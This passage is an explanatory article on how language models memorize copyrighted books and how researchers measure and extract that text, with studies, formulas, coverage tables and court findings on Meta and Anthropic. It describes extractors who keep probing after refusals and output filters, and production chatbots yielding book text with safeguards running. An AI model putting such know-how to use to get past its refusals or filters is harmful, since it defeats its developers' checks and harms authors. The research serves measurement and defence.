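# Extracting memorized books and training text from language models despite output filters

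## What a language model stores and where a filter acts

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train these models on enormous amounts of text and use them to run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of what a model learns from this text is general, such as grammar, facts and genre conventions, but it also memorizes the exact wording of some paragraphs and, in a few known cases, of nearly a whole book. Much of that wording is under copyright. Companies therefore train chatbots to decline requests to recite protected text, and some also run software that checks the answers for copied passages. Whether these measures work depends on where in the system the memorized text is stored.

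### From tokens to chatbots

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorization for lawyers, gives the example of "once upon a", after which a model whose training text included fairy tales will probably rank "time" first. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Random sampling, which is more common, draws a token according to the probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

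The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that fix how strongly each part of the network influences the next. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over the training text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that really follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. For a document of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model's probability for the whole is a product:

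Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this product. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) notes that the best possible solution to this task is to memorize the token that follows each prefix in the training set. Nothing in the objective separates learning English from memorizing a page. The main obstacle to memorization is the quantity of training text.

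Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the first half of a paragraph, it writes a second half. To turn it into a chatbot, the developer trains it further to reply helpfully and comply with the company's policies. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the chatbot to decline certain requests. The further training changes how the model responds but does not clear out the stored text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered training text from ChatGPT and concluded that the alignment techniques then in use did not eliminate memorization.

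Models also differ in how much access they give outsiders. Meta's Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, choose the decoding procedure and read exact probabilities. A production chatbot's weights stay on the company's computers. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) could send prompts and receive text, but they could not see the probabilities.

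### Why some passages stick

Memorization means that the weights encode specific training text, whether or not anyone can get it out. Extraction means getting the model to output that text, exactly or almost exactly. Regurgitation is any output that repeats training text, including when the user wasn't trying to get it. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that memorization happens during training and that regurgitation is a later symptom of it.

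Around 2020, many researchers doubted that large language models memorized much of their training text. Developers removed duplicate documents from huge collections of text and trained the models on what remained, often in a single pass. The models predicted unseen text nearly as well as training text, which usually indicates that a model has generalized. Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can predict unseen text well on average and still memorize particular passages. They generated many samples from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and looked for text to which it gave suspiciously high probability compared with other measures. They picked 1,800 candidates, which OpenAI helped them check against the training data, and found that 604 contained memorized text, including news headlines, software licences and the contact details of private individuals. They extended one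 fragment of source code to 1,450 lines, word for word.

The same study gave an early hint that repetition and model size affect memorization. One document in the training data contained a set of web links, some repeated hundreds of times and others only a few. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every tested link that occurred 33 times or more. In the same test, the medium version reproduced about half of the links, and the smallest reproduced none.

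Two years later Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, turned the hint into curves. They used GPT-Neo, a family of models from 125 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on a public collection called the Pile. From that collection they drew about 500,000 passages and split each into a prefix, which they gave to the model, and a suffix of 50 tokens, roughly 25 words. A passage counted only if greedy decoding reproduced the suffix exactly. Three factors mattered:

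- **Repetition.** The more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more likely the model was to complete it. Passages with only a few copies rarely came out, though some did.
- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in size raised the share of completed passages by 19 percentage points.
- **Prompt length.** The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of passages after a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

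These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text, so they do not estimate how much of the Pile a model has memorized. To estimate that, the team drew passages at random and found that the largest model had memorized at least 1%. They also tested whether a capable model could complete the passages by guessing well. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6% of the passages in the main sample, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

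Repetition and model size affect what a model stores in its weights. A longer prompt only brings out text that is already stored, so someone who tests a model with short prompts and sees no copying learns rather little about what it stores.

The curves were less regular outside the GPT-Neo family. OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated collection that overlapped with the Pile, showed the same trends but memorized far less. Its 66-billion-weight version memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Careful preparation of the data might explain this, or the data might have differed enough to change which text the models memorized. The team could not tell which because it did not have OPT's original training set.

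Another weakness of observational studies is that a passage that occurs often may also be easy to predict. To address this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models on the same English text, but inserted chosen passages into one model's data up to 256 times, assigning the number of copies at random. Repetition caused memorization, but the effect depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the collection, so the same number led to less memorization among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer held the passages. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it retained more than if the copies had been spread throughout training.

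Wei and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how well their smaller models memorized passages from popular and obscure books, and only a slight difference in the larger, although they had expected passages from popular books to be memorized better. Both kinds of passage received controlled numbers of copies, so fame by itself seems to add little. If famous books are memorized more, the more likely reason is the number of copies and quotations in circulation. Even so, nobody can yet predict reliably which passages a model will retain. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, say that the reasons are not fully understood, and that most of the models they tested did not memorize most of the books.

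### How books reached the training data

Much of the evidence on memorized books concerns one collection, Books3. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a copy, made available by Shawn Presser, of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Gao, Biderman and colleagues added Books3 to the Pile, where it supplied about 12% of the text by weight, because books help research on long passages and coherent storytelling. Books3 holds 196,640 books, according to *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a suit by authors against Anthropic. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing that its compilers had used unauthorized copies.

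Library Genesis, or LibGen, is much bigger. It is a shadow library, an online repository that offers free downloads of books and articles regardless of copyright. Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies from it in June 2021 and trained various models on parts of what it had collected.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how Meta came to train on books. One of Meta's expert witnesses called books "long but consistent", which makes them useful for teaching a model to handle long text, and they are usually better written than web pages. Meta first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for AI training, and only one quoted a price. In spring 2023, after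 the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on its LibGen copies. It had already trained on Books3, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Meta used for the first three generations of Llama.

Developers often gave books extra weight in training, and repetition makes memorization more likely. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the first generation, reports about two passes over the book collections and only one over most other data. Two passes are far fewer than the 33 repetitions in the GPT-2 test, but shadow libraries overlap and may hold several copies of the same title. Anthropic's library held five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*. The company could delete duplicates before training, and the ruling does not establish how many of the five it used to train any model.

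### One request, five places to stop a copy

Suppose somebody asks a production chatbot for the first chapter of a recent novel. The company has already had three chances to prevent a copy. When it chose the training data, it could have left the novel out or removed extra copies. After it produced the weights, it could have retrained or edited the model to remove the passage. It then trained the model to refuse such requests, so the chatbot may answer that it cannot recite the text.

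If the chatbot starts to comply, a filter can still act at two points. During decoding, the system can block a token that would complete a copied run of words, so the model must choose a different one. After decoding, a duplicate-detection filter can compare the answer with an index of existing text and block, cut or flag a match before the user sees it. Some services also screen the incoming request.

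Only the first two places affect what the model stores. Decoding rules and output filters act on the model's predictions or the finished text without changing the weights. Refusal training is a less obvious case because it does adjust the weights. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues thought further training might make a model lose some of what it had memorized. The later result on ChatGPT shows that, in practice, a lot of memorized text survives. Refusal training makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal, but the novel's sequence of tokens can remain available to anyone who gets past that beginning.

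Meta's case shows how easily evidence about a model's outputs can be mistaken for evidence about what it stores. The court found that Meta's later training against reciting protected text appeared to have worked, because Meta's expert, using prompts designed to provoke copying, could get no more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books out of any model. That result covers thirteen authors and one method of testing, and it does not settle what the weights contain. In the Anthropic case, the court treated storage and output separately. It assumed without deciding that the models held compressed copies of the authors' books, and noted that filtering software stood between those models and the public. The authors did not allege that Claude had given any user a copy.

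A person who downloads an open-weight model gets everything it has memorized and can run the model without the company's decoding rules or output filter.

### The ordinary user and the determined extractor

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and its complaint showed GPT-4 reproducing hundreds of words of *Times* articles almost exactly. The newspaper had prompted the model with prefixes from the articles that ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs. OpenAI replied that this was misuse and "not typical or allowed user activity". Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the capacity to copy is in the model, which could, with some probability, produce the same text for a user who was not trying to extract it.

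These positions are compatible because OpenAI's is about how often copying happens and Cooper and Grimmelmann's is about where the copy is. Weighing them requires separating ordinary users from people trying to extract training text. Ordinary users want a summary, a piece of code or a story. They seldom paste in several hundred tokens of a published work, the kind of long prefix that brings out memorized passages. Such passages still appear occasionally. Carlini and colleagues found at least one among 1,000 samples of GPT-3's writing that OpenAI had published.

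The determined extractor wants the text itself. This person may already have part of the book, can try thousands of times, has money to spend, and can change approach after each refusal or blocked answer. Ahmed and colleagues took this role in 2025 and obtained book text from four production chatbots with their safeguards running, though the amount varied widely.

A filter that catches nearly every accidental copy may still fail against someone who keeps probing for the copies it misses. The question is whether filters on a chatbot's output stop determined users from extracting text the model has memorized, or only keep ordinary users from copying it by accident.

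## When matching text proves memorization

If a chatbot's answer contains a paragraph from a novel, the model may have memorized the novel. But the user may also have pasted the paragraph into the request, or the wording may be so conventional that any good model of English would produce it. A count of how much text gets past a filter is a poor measure of memorization if it mixes these cases.

Researchers therefore distinguish three claims. Comparing the output with the original is enough to show that a model produced a text. Showing that the model memorized the text is harder, because that claim is about the weights and the output is only evidence for it. Showing that somebody could realistically extract the text also requires knowing how many attempts it would take. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025)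 uses "completion" when a model correctly continues a known passage, and "extraction" only when the passage can also be shown to have been in the training data.

### The prefix-suffix test

The usual test, from the GPT-Neo study, gives the model a 50-token prefix and requires it to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes this as the field's minimum length for a claim of extraction, since shorter matches are too often coincidence. The number is a convention, and length alone does not prove memorization, because a model can easily continue a list of consecutive numbers for 50 tokens without having memorized anything.

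With greedy decoding the test has a yes-or-no result, but under random sampling the same prefix may lead to the suffix on only some attempts. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues therefore measured the extraction probability, the chance that the model, given the prefix, produces the exact suffix in one attempt. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x₁₀₀ it is a product of 50 factors:

p = Pr(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × Pr(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × Pr(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

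To compute p, the tester runs the model once over the whole passage and multiplies together the probabilities of the true next tokens under the chosen decoding rule. This requires an open-weight model, but it avoids sampling thousands of answers.

Because p is a product of token probabilities, it shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. If the model gives every token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a 100-token suffix, it would be about 0.003%. So even a small p can be a sign of unusual confidence. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token. Ordinary prose leaves a choice of words at almost every step, so a model that has never seen a passage rarely stays that sure of it for 50 tokens.

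The probability p also determines how many attempts it takes to extract the suffix. The chance that the suffix appears at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. A passage with p = 0.1% thus needs about 3,000 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, there is still a 37% chance that it has not appeared. The 30-billion-weight version of the first Llama generation completed a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 35%, so the exact words should turn up, on average, within three attempts.

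### Matches that prove little

The simplest false positive comes from asking a model to repeat text in its prompt. If a user types the opening sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will usually do so, whether or not it has memorized the sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran this deliberately flawed test on a large scale in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They asked a chat version of OLMo 2, whose training data are public, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 written later. It repeated 70.1% of the old passages exactly and 70.6% of the new ones. Someone who tested only the old passages could have mistaken this repetition for a 70% extraction rate.

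The same mistake is harder to spot when software writes the prompts. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a test in which a program searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence. The sentence counts as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly relaxed version to Llama 2. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky passed, with a 14-token prompt for a 17-token quotation. A remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta had trained the model, also passed, with 22 tokens for 23. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several of its words. Passing this test therefore does not show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

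A prompt can also reveal the target text without quoting it at length. A detailed summary of a page supplies names, events and phrases in the right order, and a capable model can use them to rebuild short stretches of the original. The risk of mistaking this for memorization grows when the test accepts very short matches. Cooper's invented example is "two cups on the table", five words that a model might have memorized from a novel or might have written without memorizing them. Cooper makes both objections to a recent measure that counts runs of five words.

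Famous quotations raise a different problem, because a model has often memorized them, but not necessarily from the book being tested. In the 2025 book study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It completed passages in four small areas of the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which Coates quotes and many websites reproduce. Phi 4 had almost certainly seen these words, though not in Coates's book. A long match can therefore show that a model memorized a text without showing where the text came from, which matters when an author wants to prove that a company trained on a particular book.

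### Comparing with text the model never saw

A negative control can reveal flaws in the repetition test by running the same procedure on text the model cannot have memorized. The 2025 book study's controls included four books published after the Llama 3.1 models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in these books came near the 0.1% threshold. In one novel, with longer prefixes, only one of about 62,000 passages reached a probability of even 1 in 10 quadrillion. These results showed that 0.1% was a cautious threshold, but not how much lower it could safely be.

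In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues turn the control into a rule for setting the threshold. They call the approach a matched comparison, and for passages sampled from a larger population it takes the form of a conformal test, a standard statistical method based on ranks. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the decoding rule, the prompts and the way of scoring, and choose an acceptable false-positive rate α. All this happens before anyone looks at a score.
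2. Draw N control passages that the model has not seen, by the same method as the passages under test. They should have the same source, format and length.
3. Score every control, for example by the probability p, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Compute K = α(N + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the Kth-highest control score.
5. Score the passage under test. If it scores strictly above the threshold, claim that the model memorized it. If not, make no claim.

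If the model had not seen the passage under test, the passage's score would be one more draw from the same pool as the control scores. It would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top K would be at most K/(N + 1), which is no more than α. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores. With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, K is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. The smallest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls can guarantee is 1 in 5,001, so a stricter test needs more controls.

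The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of controls that could have been drawn. For 95% of these sets, the true false-positive rate at this setting is between 0.03% and 0.2%. The test also doesn't limit how often memorized passages are missed. A memorized passage may score below the threshold because this prompt or decoding rule fails to elicit it.

Comparison with control passages makes a special rule against repetition unnecessary. If the model repeats unseen passages as readily as old ones, the controls score as high as the passages under test, the threshold rises, and almost nothing passes. Earlier work, starting with the 2020 study of GPT-2, excluded by hand prompts that asked the model to repeat text. That study had already noted that a model asked to repeat a sentence would meet its definition of extraction.

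### What the comparison finds on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion weights. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of 10 or 50.

With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate from the controls was 1.84%. Without controls, a researcher would have attributed all 7.54% to memorization, although the model completes unseen text about 24% as often. With 50-token suffixes, it completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. Even that came from a single control passage, which turned out to contain older text.

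Long suffixes reveal more memorization than short ones when the false-positive rate is held at about 0.1%. At that rate, a 10-token suffix counts as memorized only if its probability is above 95%, because so many unseen phrases of that length are highly predictable. A 50-token suffix needs a probability of only about 1 in 100,000. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues could claim memorization for 1.06% of the passages with short suffixes and 2.64% with long ones. This is a good reason for the 50-token convention, though the gain is gradual, with no jump at 50.

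Larger models complete more training text, but they are also better at predicting text in general, so more completions may not mean more memorization. The same method helps separate the two effects. Cooper and colleagues calibrated each size of OLMo 2 separately. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of passages with evidence of memorization still rose with size, from 7.62% at 7 billion weights to 9.08% at 13 billion and 11.38% at 32 billion. At the stricter rate of 0.1%, the two larger models were level.

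All of this depends on the quality of the controls. If they are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold comes out too low and the real false-positive rate is higher than the certified one. No calculation can exclude this. If some controls contain training text, the threshold comes out too high and the test misses real memorization. Cooper and colleagues found old text in 12 of their 5,000 controls, and removing those 12 raised the measured rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. A publication date after the end of training is therefore weak evidence that a text is new.

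### Thresholds for whole books

The conformal test does not apply to a single book, because a book is not a sample from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead compared a title from Books3 with a later book by the same author. They used Llama 3.1 70B to score overlapping passages throughout both books, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. They removed quotations of older text from the later book, such as the lines of Poe's "The Raven" that recur in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then set the threshold at the later book's highest remaining score, rounded up to the next power of ten. The table gives the results as coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one suffix scoring above the threshold.

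| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | not reported |

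These thresholds are very low, but no passage of the author's own prose in the control book reached even 10⁻²¹, which requires an average probability of about 38% per token over 50 tokens. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data like the others, yet only one of its passages beat the control, so the method does not simply flag every book the model was trained on.

The evidence for books is of a weaker kind than the evidence for Wikipedia. Each threshold is the maximum from one other book, and neighbouring passages share most of their text, so there is no certified false-positive rate. Another Dan Brown novel might have given a different threshold. Most of the coverage remains when the threshold is 100,000 times higher (last column), which is somewhat reassuring.

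### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the passages that each model could complete by producing the next 25 tokens when given the first 25. Then they deleted those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the figure fell to about 1%.

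To find the cause, the researchers searched for a random selection of the surviving passages, and for each one they found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. Under the strictest filter, a larger share of the surviving passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage independently.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts, including an excerpt from a *New York Times* article, and trained existing models on thousands of corrupted copies. They used random tokens or changes of capitalization so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. Many of the models could then complete the original almost perfectly, and in some settings word for word. Liu and colleagues accept that the corrupted copies clearly contained information about the text. They are criticizing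 the common practice of deciding whether a text was "in" the training data by looking for shared runs of tokens.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make a more general objection. A model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before, so producing a string does not prove that the model memorized it. They propose to measure memorization by compression instead:

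mem(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here H is the number of bits needed to encode the passage x. In the first term, the encoding can use a reference model θ, which stands for general knowledge of the language. In the second, it can also use the model under test, θ̂. The difference is the information the tested model holds about this particular passage. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated sets of web text of different sizes. On very small sets, the models could complete every training passage from a 32-token prefix. As the sets grew, the completion rate fell until it almost equalled the rate on unseen text. They concluded that, for large sets of this kind, generalization explained all the remaining completions.

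Cooper and colleagues reply that neither study removed near-duplicates of training text from the passages it treated as unseen. If someone deletes one exact copy of a line of the US Constitution from the training data and the model still completes the line, it most likely memorized the line from another copy. They add that a negative result for one procedure has no bearing on a calibrated result for another.

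The reply succeeds against Liu and colleagues, whose own search for near-duplicates supports it. Their work still shows that deleting exact copies of a text does not remove it from the training data. The reply is less decisive against Morris and colleagues, who compared training passages with unseen ones, much as Cooper and colleagues did. But their finding concerns average passages without duplicates, whereas passages from popular books are not average and are often duplicated. Morris and colleagues also estimate that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They measured this on models with at most about 20 million weights, but if it holds for a model with 8 billion, that model's capacity is 3.6 gigabytes. This is a tiny fraction of the 7 terabytes of text used to train one such model, but enough for some 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. Limited capacity therefore prevents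 a model from memorizing most of its training text, but not from memorizing a few books completely.

### Memorized but out of reach

The low thresholds for books create a new problem. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ may be memorized, but a 95% chance of seeing it would require 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. It would be absurd to call such text extractable, although many earlier definitions allowed it.

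Cooper and colleagues therefore define extractable memorization by two conditions. The passage must score above the threshold from a matched comparison, which shows that the model memorized it. A fixed procedure must also produce the passage within a stated number of queries, with a stated probability. As an example, they choose 100,000 queries and a 95% chance of success, which requires a probability of at least about 0.003% per query.

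The two conditions give very different results for *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama 3.1 70B memorized 68.5% of the book by the first condition, but only 12.3% can also be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries. More than half the book is therefore in the weights but can't be extracted just by repeating the same short prompts. If up to five tokens of each suffix may differ, the extractable share rises to 18.7%. The memorized share falls to 51.5%, but only because the near-verbatim calculation gives a lower bound that misses some very improbable passages.

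How much of the book can be extracted depends on the method and the amount of computation. Cooper and colleagues also searched systematically through the model's likely continuations, which takes about as much computation as 20 random samples per passage. This search recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, including 1.8% of the book that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts per passage. A longer prefix can also make the same suffix more probable. A determined extractor may therefore be able to recover more than the measured share by using a better method and more computation.

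## How much of a book an open-weight model holds

The prefix-suffix test measures one passage at a time, but an author usually wants to know how much of a whole book a model holds. Cooper and colleagues designed their 2025 study to answer that question. An early version covered 36 books, and the July 2026 version covers 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight models. Its more than 3,000 experiments would have taken a single graphics processor 394 days. The team tested models that only continue a text, not chatbots.

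### A window moving through the book

The procedure starts at the first character of a book, takes 100 tokens of text, and computes the extraction probability p of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. It then moves the starting point ten characters forward and repeats the computation until it reaches the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The overlap is deliberate because outsiders rarely know where a developer's software split a book for training, and the same lines may be easier to extract from one starting point than from another. Trying many starting points reveals more of what the model has memorized.

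The results for a book combine into its coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability reaches a threshold τ:

coverage(τ) = (characters inside at least one suffix with p ≥ τ) ÷ (all characters in the book)

The coverage figures below are for τ = 0.1% unless another threshold appears beside them.

Coverage is a generous measure in one respect, because a character counts as covered if the model succeeds on any one of the windows that test it. A 50-token suffix is roughly 200 characters long, so about 20 windows test each character. Coverage is therefore usually higher than the model's success rate on passages drawn at random from the same book. High coverage also doesn't mean that anyone could get the model to produce the whole book in one continuous output, because the test supplies a correct prefix from the book before each suffix.

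For Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, coverage of the file containing George Orwell's *1984* is 81.2% at the usual threshold of 0.1% and still 54.4% at a threshold of 25%. The second figure means that for more than half of the text, someone who supplied the right prefix would need about four attempts or fewer to get the next 50 tokens word for word. The file also contains an editor's foreword and an appendix that were not memorized, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that the model memorized the novel itself from beginning to end.

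### What an average hides

Earlier research mostly reported averages, so the team computed them too. They drew 4,000 books at random from Books3, took ten separate passages from each, and measured how many of the 40,000 passages a model could complete with a probability of at least 0.1%. They did this three times for each of 13 models. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate, about 0.6%. Companies defending copyright suits often cite rates like this as evidence that memorization is a rare bug.

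The rate is low, but Books3 is large. In a collection of nearly 200,000 books, 0.6% is as much text as about 1,200 complete books. An average cannot show whether a model has picked up a sentence here and there from everything or most of the text of a few titles. The results for single books show that much of it is concentrated:

| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 |
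|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8% | 36.4% | 96.3% | 58.2% | 1.7% |
| *1984* | 67.3% | 71.2% | 81.2% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| *The Hobbit* | 19.8% | 15.0% | 68.7% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| *The Alchemist* | 11.9% | 10.8% | 49.1% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| *Beloved* | 1.9% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 1.2% | under 0.1% | none |
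| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

*Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the authors' suit against Meta. At thresholds of 1% and above, its coverage is under 0.4% for every model. Most of the 200 books have similarly low coverage, and the models can complete little of them beyond the copyright notice.

Llama 3.1 70B has coverage above 50% for 15 of the 200 books. Some are in the public domain and have been widely available online for decades, such as *Frankenstein* and *Pride and Prejudice*. Others are under copyright, including all four *Harry Potter* novels in the sample and two books by J. R. R. Tolkien. Coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book is still 90.9% at a probability threshold of 1%, 75.4% at 10% and 43.3% at 50%.

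The figure of 15 in 200 is not a reliable estimate for the whole of Books3, because the team drew only 100 of the books at random. They chose the other 100 by hand, adding more bestsellers after they noticed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some very popular books. *The Alchemist*, however, came from the random half.

### Why one book and not another

Most of the books at the top of the list are popular, as expected from the number of copies in circulation, but popularity doesn't reliably predict coverage for a particular title. *Gone Girl* sold millions of copies, yet its coverage for Llama 3.1 70B is 2.1%, compared with 36.3% for the self-help book *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*. Coverage also varies among books by the same author. For Ta-Nehisi Coates, who was also a plaintiff against Meta, it is 14.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% for *The Water Dancer* and zero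 for *The Beautiful Struggle*.

A model's size strongly affects how much of a book it holds. Coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book is only 2.6% in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. But models of similar size also differ widely. Coverage of James Joyce's *Ulysses* rises from 1.6% in the largest first-generation Llama model to 10.1% in its second-generation counterpart and 76.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, although Meta trained all three on Books3. Meta later added books from LibGen, which would have brought in second copies of many titles. Cooper and colleagues doubt that a small number of extra copies explains the whole increase, and say they do not know what does.

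Qwen 2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, memorized much less of most of these books than Llama 3.1 70B, even though it predicts text better on average and scores higher on standard benchmarks. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models reproduce famous books simply because they predict all text better. The difference in memorization must come largely from how the two companies prepared their data and trained their models.

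Qwen 2.5 is also one of the few measured models newer than Llama 3.1, by about two months. Its 58.2% for *Harry Potter* and 80.5% for John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* show that heavy memorization of single books continued after Llama 3.1 and occurs in models from companies other than Meta. Alibaba has not disclosed whether it used Books3, so the evidence shows only that Qwen's training data contained these passages in some form. All the models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. Models of equal size and nearly equal age can differ by a factor of eight on *The Alchemist*, so the figures don't show how much later open-weight models memorize.

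### What longer prefixes add

For four of the books, Cooper and colleagues also varied the prefix length from 25 to 800 tokens while keeping the suffix at 50. For Llama 3.1 70B and Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800. Most of the novel was in the weights, but the 50-token prefixes were too short to extract much of it.

Longer prefixes do not raise coverage for every book, so 600 words of context are not enough for a good model to work out what comes next in any text. Coverage of Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* stays near zero at every prefix length. Longer prefixes extract most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but they still miss some stretches, including one of about 45,000 characters. The gains shrink as the prefixes get longer. Even 800-token prefixes fail to extract most of each book from the small 8-billion-weight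 Llama.

The controls support the same conclusion. Phi 4, a 14-billion-weight model that Microsoft trained mostly on synthetic text and without whole copyrighted books, did not complete the distinctive prose of the four books even with longer prefixes. The team found every passage it did complete in several places on the web. Each *Harry Potter* passage was on at least three pages, and the *Beloved* passages were quotations that readers had posted on sites such as Goodreads. Nearly all the other models also assigned high probabilities to the same passages.

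The test did register some passages from *Careless People*, Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir of working at Facebook, even though it was a control book published after the models' training. The book takes its title from a line in *The Great Gatsby*, which it quotes at the front, and Llama 3.1 70B completed that quotation with a probability of 2.8%. The other hits were mainly statements by Mark Zuckerberg and his company that newspapers had widely reprinted.

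Coverage with 50-token prefixes is therefore a lower bound, and for some books a very loose one. The high threshold also lowers the estimate. For *The Da Vinci Code* it gives 10.1%, while Cooper and colleagues found 68.5% with a calibrated threshold.

### A whole book from its opening words

The sliding-window method measures memorization well, but it would be an impractical way to extract a book. The user would have to supply half of the text as prefixes, might need a thousand attempts for a single suffix, and could not tell which output was correct.

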